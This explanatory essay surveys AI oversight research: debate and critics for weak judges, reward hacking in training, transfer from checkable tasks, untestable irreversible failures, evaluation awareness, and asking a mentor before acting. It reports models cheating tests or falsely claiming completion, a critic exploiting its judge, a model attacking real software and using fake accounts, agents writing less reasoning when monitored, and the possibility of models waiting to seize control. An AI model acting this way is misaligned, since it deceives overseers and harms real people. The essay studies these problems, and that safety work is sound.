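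Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that new drugs need long trials in patients, and they think such delays may limit how fast AI can improve itself. Delay also weakens Christiano's argument that retraining can replace foresight, because the system makes more decisions before it can learn from any of them. If a health assistant advises a million people a year and the harm takes ten years to appear, it will have advised ten million people before the first label arrives.

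Other outcomes are hard to interpret. Silver and Sutton suggest that an AI system working to reduce global warming could learn from measured levels of carbon dioxide. But those levels depend on what the whole world burns, so one system's contribution would be hard to detect. Similarly, a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered without it.

A model can also raise its score without getting better at what people care about. A tutor that learns from exam results might drill its pupils on likely questions instead of teaching them the language. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible programming tasks. GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of attempts. Running the tests measures an outcome, but a program can pass them without working.

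Silver and Sutton propose letting people adjust the reward as they go. The system would combine several measurements into one score, and users' reports of their satisfaction would change how the measurements are combined. If a system began making far too many paperclips, people would notice and correct it before it used up the world's resources. Silver and Sutton add that this doesn't guarantee success. The approach depends on people noticing harm while they can still undo it, and a user's satisfaction is itself a human judgement. The owner of ARC's imaginary vault could be satisfied because they didn't know the diamond was gone.

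### Can AI systems help people judge?

If people can't judge an answer on their own, a second AI system could point out its flaws. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. In critique, one system answers and another comments on the answer. The judge only has to check the errors a critic points out, not find them.

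Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser instead argued for one statement, true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. When several judges' votes were weighted and combined, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

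These are real gains, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study on claims about COVID-19, found that debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

Replacing the people with weaker AI judges gives mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

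In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when a critic helps a weak judge decide whether a stronger model has correctly solved a programming task or visual puzzle. Adding a critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judges approved fewer wrong answers. In one of these pairings, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the stronger model solved 62.5%. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and adding it made no difference. The judges in those pairings also checked less for themselves once they had a critic's opinion to summarise.

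When a plan is beyond human judgement, the critic could easily be better than the judge, but it is harder to ensure that people can check what the critic says. A physicist can confirm an arithmetic mistake in an accelerator design within minutes, but if the flaw depends on physics that no person knows, the physicist must again decide which AI system sounds more convincing. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues in which debate did better than three other kinds of oversight, but all four succeeded less often as the system under oversight grew stronger.

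### What happens when models train to win over a judge

Helping a judge assess one answer is easier than providing a score for training, because training rewards a model for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They had the correct answers but did not use them in training. Instead, a weaker model judged each solution, and the model being trained was rewarded when the judge approved.

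Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising approval. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its best accuracy.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
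| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, but that was only two percentage points. The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important because, without correct answers, nobody would know when to stop training.

The critic also had to be restrained, because the judge favoured long replies. In early experiments, the critic's replies grew until it won almost every case, right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but these also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. They expect players in debate training to exploit the judge like this unless developers restrict them. They could see the problem because answers in mathematics can be checked. With plans that nobody can judge, a critic that exploits its judge would look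 much like one that is right.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that debate can settle the broadest questions, such as whether a new AI system is safe to use. Debate can split such a question into smaller ones, but experts may disagree about those too, and someone then has to combine the answers. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is about one in ten. Judges who check each study separately could miss that the studies share an assumption.

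### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers could instead train models on tasks with reliable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and hope that the skills carry over to tasks that lack such answers. The results so far depend heavily on which tasks researchers compare.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87% on the kinds of task the models had trained on and fell by 3.19% on other kinds. Results varied widely between models. One trained on programming gained 30% there and lost 23% elsewhere, while one trained on mathematics gained 5.1% there and 1.7% elsewhere. Because these models had trained in many different ways, the researchers also trained three copies of one small model themselves. Training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but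 neither reliably improved performance in law, finance or medicine.

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from Yin, Fu and colleagues' *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They trained a model with four billion adjustable values on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some versions learned from a program that checks final answers against the correct ones, and others from a reward model trained on human preferences.

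| Training | Mathematics test | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, scored by an answer checker | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

The last column gives how often another language model preferred the trained model's reply to a standard one. Training on mathematics alone raised this from 4.3% to 29.9%, so some of what the model learned clearly carried over to conversation. Part of the gain may have come from learning to give complete, orderly answers, since the original model had never been trained to hold a conversation. Training on conversation achieved about twice as much, and it improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

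Training a model on 46 times as many questions with known answers, from many subjects, didn't close the gap. It scored 30.3% on open-ended requests. Developers can use human preferences to close the rest of the gap for conversation, but they have no trustworthy preferences for tasks beyond human judgement.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (October 2026) found even less transfer. Training a small model on reasoning problems raised its score on a mathematics competition from 30% to as much as 41%, depending on the method. On two tests meant to measure transfer, one on criticising reasoning and one on laboratory research, no method changed the score by much more than one point.

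Larger models are similarly uneven. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes AI systems that can convert a large program to another language in a week but struggle to do original research from start to finish. The usual explanation is that training favours tasks where good and bad results are easy to tell apart. The Navier–Stokes proof fits, since it was original research whose final result could be verified by a checker.

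Some researchers expect the gap to close as developers train models on more kinds of checkable task. They can point to models that already write well, even though no program can check whether writing is good. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing, so models had reliable human feedback to learn from. To measure transfer to harder judgements, they suggest giving models research problems that people solved only after the models' training cutoff. Experts could then score the results against what researchers found. For problems nobody has solved, developers would need a theory that predicts when a skill carries over, and no such theory exists yet.

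## Which situations cannot be sampled before they happen?

Some situations are missing from training data even though everyone agrees on what a model should do in them. Any engineer can say that a model should not wipe a hospital's only backup, but nobody can collect a thousand real examples of unmonitored models that had the chance to do it.

### When one trial is too many

Engineers usually measure how often something fails by trying it many times. If n trials pass without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, by the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 clean ones. But suppose the true rate is exactly one in 1,000. The chance of getting through all 3,000 trials without a failure is then

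0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so the trials have a 95% chance of causing the failure. That is acceptable if the failure is a dented bumper, but not if nobody can undo it.

Driving offers a way round this, because serious crashes have milder, more common counterparts. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes that injured someone, but only about three that caused a serious injury or death. Engineers can study the injury crashes to learn how the serious ones happen, but they can't work out the number of serious crashes from the injury count alone. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 would have included about ten serious crashes, about three times the actual number. Near misses are a good guide to disasters only once people know how often one leads to the other, which they learn from past disasters.

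Simulation helps too. A simulated car can hit a simulated pedestrian any number of times, and engineers can check the braking and sensors on a test track.

For some first events, people have no such record and no faithful simulator. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls one of these cases the King Lear problem, after the king who had to decide how much power to give each daughter before he gave up the throne. AI systems may behave well while people are in control, but that is weak evidence of what they would do if they could take control. Nobody can test this cleanly, because people are still in control during any test.

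Whether such an event would have near misses depends on the model. A reckless model would try smaller things first, and people would catch some of them. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, tried to attack real people's software that had nothing to do with the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Researchers could study that incident, but a model that waited until it was likely to succeed would leave them no earlier attempts to study. A model with no recorded incidents could therefore be safe, or it could be waiting.

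Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assesses irreversible and reversible threats separately. It concludes that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe of either kind arising from the company's own use of its models. It bases its case that hidden, severe faults are unlikely partly on experience with earlier models. That experience is reasonable evidence if each model resembles the last, but the report acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

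The report describes safeguards that review a model's actions afterwards and others that block an action or confine the model. Review may be enough for reversible mistakes, but a block against an irreversible one has to work the first time.

### When a model recognises the test

Developers test a model under supervision and then release it to work with much less. If the model can't distinguish testing from use, its behaviour in tests is a fair sample of its behaviour in use, at least for the kinds of task the tests cover. If it can, the tests measure how it behaves when it detects signs of a test. Christiano named this as one of two dangers in his exchange with Casper.

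Suppose, as the worst case, that a model misbehaves only when it classifies its input as real use rather than a test, and that developers see no misbehaviour in 1,000 tests. The table gives the highest rate of misbehaviour in real use that is consistent with this result, at 95% confidence.

| Tests the model recognises | Tests that reveal anything | Highest rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
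| Half | 500 | 0.6% |
| 96% | 40 | 7.2% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

In the last row, the developers have no sample from the situation that matters. In importance-weighting terms, p(x) is zero there, so neither reweighting nor more tests of the same sort can help. Training has the same weakness if the model recognises that it is supervised, because every example then fits both "behave well" and "behave well when someone may be checking".

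Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone and has stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports. The table uses this 96%, but considering a possibility is different from believing it, so the true number of informative tests may be much higher than 40 in 1,000.

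*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method and results of a narrower measurement from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity goes through each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator could connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made.

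| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

Reading internal activity matters here because a model's output may not reveal a suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, described test awareness in that model as significant and not always put into words. The August risk report lists, among the limits of its assessment, the possibility that test awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

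### Does suspicion change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude. It allows the model to say that it suspects a test but advises it to act as though the consequences may be real. Safety depends on how much a model's behaviour differs between when it believes it is being tested and when it believes it isn't, and counting how often it suspects a test doesn't measure that difference.

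Anthropic's 43% covers only cases where awareness of a test appears to have shaped a choice, not every case where the model suspected one. The choice could have been to act more carefully, to act less carefully because nobody real would suffer, or to tell the user that the task looked artificial. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. cheema also finds the report's wording too unclear to establish how common test awareness is.

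In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a program was monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技. Shorter reasoning gives a monitor less information, but it doesn't show that the agents' actions also changed.

In the July incident, however, the model was wrong to believe it was in a simulation. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. A model that too readily assumes it is being tested can therefore harm real people because it thinks they are simulated. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a belief that it was in a simulation can't explain those attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other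 companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Either better training or a stronger suspicion of being tested could explain the improvement. Researchers would have to compare the same model in the same situation, with and without the suspicion, to separate the two explanations.

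Researchers could also rely less on behaviour. One hope in Cold Takes is that they will learn to read a model's aims from its internal activity, which might reveal what it would do in a situation that nobody has staged. The investigator in Anthropic's audit is an early version of this. Cold Takes also warns that if developers retrain or discard every model whose internal activity looks unsafe, they may end up selecting models that only look safe inside. But internal activity is probably much harder to fake than good behaviour, so even an imperfect reading would provide evidence that behavioural tests can't.

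In the meantime, developers have to keep watching models in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that monitoring matters more because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, but it reports that several properties that make it work are weakening.

### Asking before acting

If nobody can supply an example in advance, a model could stop and ask when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher, has built a research programme on this idea. In his example, a robot that learned to make coffee on clear worktops finds a vase in the way. Its training is consistent with both "breaking vases is fine" and "breaking vases is terrible", and it could learn which is right by asking its owner one question.

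Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell proved in 2025 that a learner can avoid catastrophe in this way under certain conditions. They measure success by the chance of getting through every decision without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances of avoiding one at each decision. Even a learner that is 99.9% safe at each decision has only about a one in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 of them safely.

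Their method has three parts:

1. The learner keeps a running guess at the rule its mentor follows, and asks the mentor at random moments to improve the guess.
2. Before it takes the action that its guess recommends, it checks whether the mentor has ever taken that action in a similar situation.
3. If the mentor has, the learner acts. Otherwise it asks.

The random questions make wrong guesses rare, and the check limits the damage from those that remain. Over time, the learner's performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions it asks the mentor about falls towards zero.

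The proof assumes that a mentor answers before the learner has to act. It also assumes that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in any similar one, and that the learner can measure similarity. Finally, the mentor's rule must come from a class simple enough to learn from examples if mistakes were harmless. The three researchers proved that without some restriction on this class, any learner must either keep asking for help at a steady rate forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

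A learner can ask its mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions and still ask a growing number of questions. If it asks 10,000 questions in its first million decisions and a million in its first billion, the share falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the total grows a hundredfold. The number of questions also depends on how many features a situation has. Suppose two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each situation, and each answer applies across a range of 0.1 in each number. About 100 answers would then cover every situation. With ten numbers, it would take about ten billion.

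Plaut and colleagues later extended the guarantee to worlds where each action changes what comes next and nobody can reset anything. Plaut and Sarah Liaw also studied learners that have no mentor but can always choose a safe action, such as doing nothing. Their method reaches the best possible performance in the long run, but under stronger assumptions.

Caution also helped language models, without new training data. Plaut and colleagues found that models acting as agents tended to continue despite signs of danger. The researchers then told the agents that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out bad consequences. The average safety score rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The models evidently had some unused ability to recognise risk. But a gain of 0.4 is modest on a three-point scale, so many risky actions probably remained.

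### Recognising what is unfamiliar

All of this depends on the learner detecting that a situation is new. No two situations are identical, so an alarm for new situations needs a rule for which differences matter, and it has to learn that rule from the same data the model was trained on. If nothing in the data shows that a difference matters, the alarm may miss it for the same reason the model does.

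A clear example is CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. Plaut and colleagues let agents ask a mentor for help in levels with displaced coins. Help improved the agents' results, but alarms based on their internal activity didn't go off until after the agents had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this activity didn't represent the coin at all, which would mean the agents couldn't tell a level with a displaced coin from any other.

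A much simpler rule, under which the agent asks for help after spending unusually long on a level, did better than the sophisticated alarms. It works because an agent that misses the coin wanders around harmlessly, which leaves time to ask for help. An irreversible action leaves no such time, so the damage may be done before there is any sign of trouble.

Language models give a more useful signal, at least on multiple-choice questions. Before chatbot training, a model's probabilities are fairly accurate, so answers it rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time. Plaut and colleagues found that chatbot training makes these probabilities inaccurate, though right answers still tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. A developer can therefore have the model decline to answer when its probability falls below some threshold. But choosing a threshold that keeps errors below, say, 1% requires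 questions with known answers that resemble the ones the model will be asked in use.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit much of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo's software correctly treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company later said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm it was safe to go. With so many signals out at once, the requests piled up, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited in the road for an answer. Waymo suspended its service.

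The cars did much of what Plaut recommends. They detected something unusual, stopped and sent questions to people who could easily give the right answer, but the supply of answers fell short. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question every ten hours, and each answer takes a minute. Two remote workers could keep up. If a power cut made every car send a question every ten minutes, the company would need 100. Plaut's guarantee concerns the share of questions over the long run. A fleet can meet it comfortably and still overwhelm the workers on one evening, because cars with the same software flag the same things as unusual at the same time.

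Stopping wasn't a safe fallback either. Many stopped cars can hold up a fire engine, even if one is only a nuisance, so whether caution causes harm may depend on what the rest of the fleet is doing.

Waymo could have sampled this situation in advance, at least in part. Single signals fail regularly, and a simulation of the whole fleet in a city without power could have shown the queue growing. Afterwards, Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. That reduces the number of questions but also removes a check, so the company has to be confident that the cars are right without it.

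### When the helper doesn't know

Plaut's learner becomes only as good as its mentor, so it copies the mentor's mistakes. The Waymo car in Austin did this when a remote worker wrongly told it that a bus was not a school bus with active signals. Waymo can reduce such mistakes by training its workers better or getting a second opinion, because the right answer is visible.

If a plan is too complex for people to judge, the learner can't find out from them whether it is good. If they refuse every such plan, the learner never learns to tell good ones from bad ones and has to keep asking. If they approve one because it looks convincing, the learner will treat that approval as evidence that similar plans are safe.

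Asking for help also assumes that the learner's goals lead it to seek the answer. Plaut accepts that a model with the wrong goals might hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends the method as part of training, to give a model a reason to ask while it is still unsure what people want, not to detect one that has already learned different goals.
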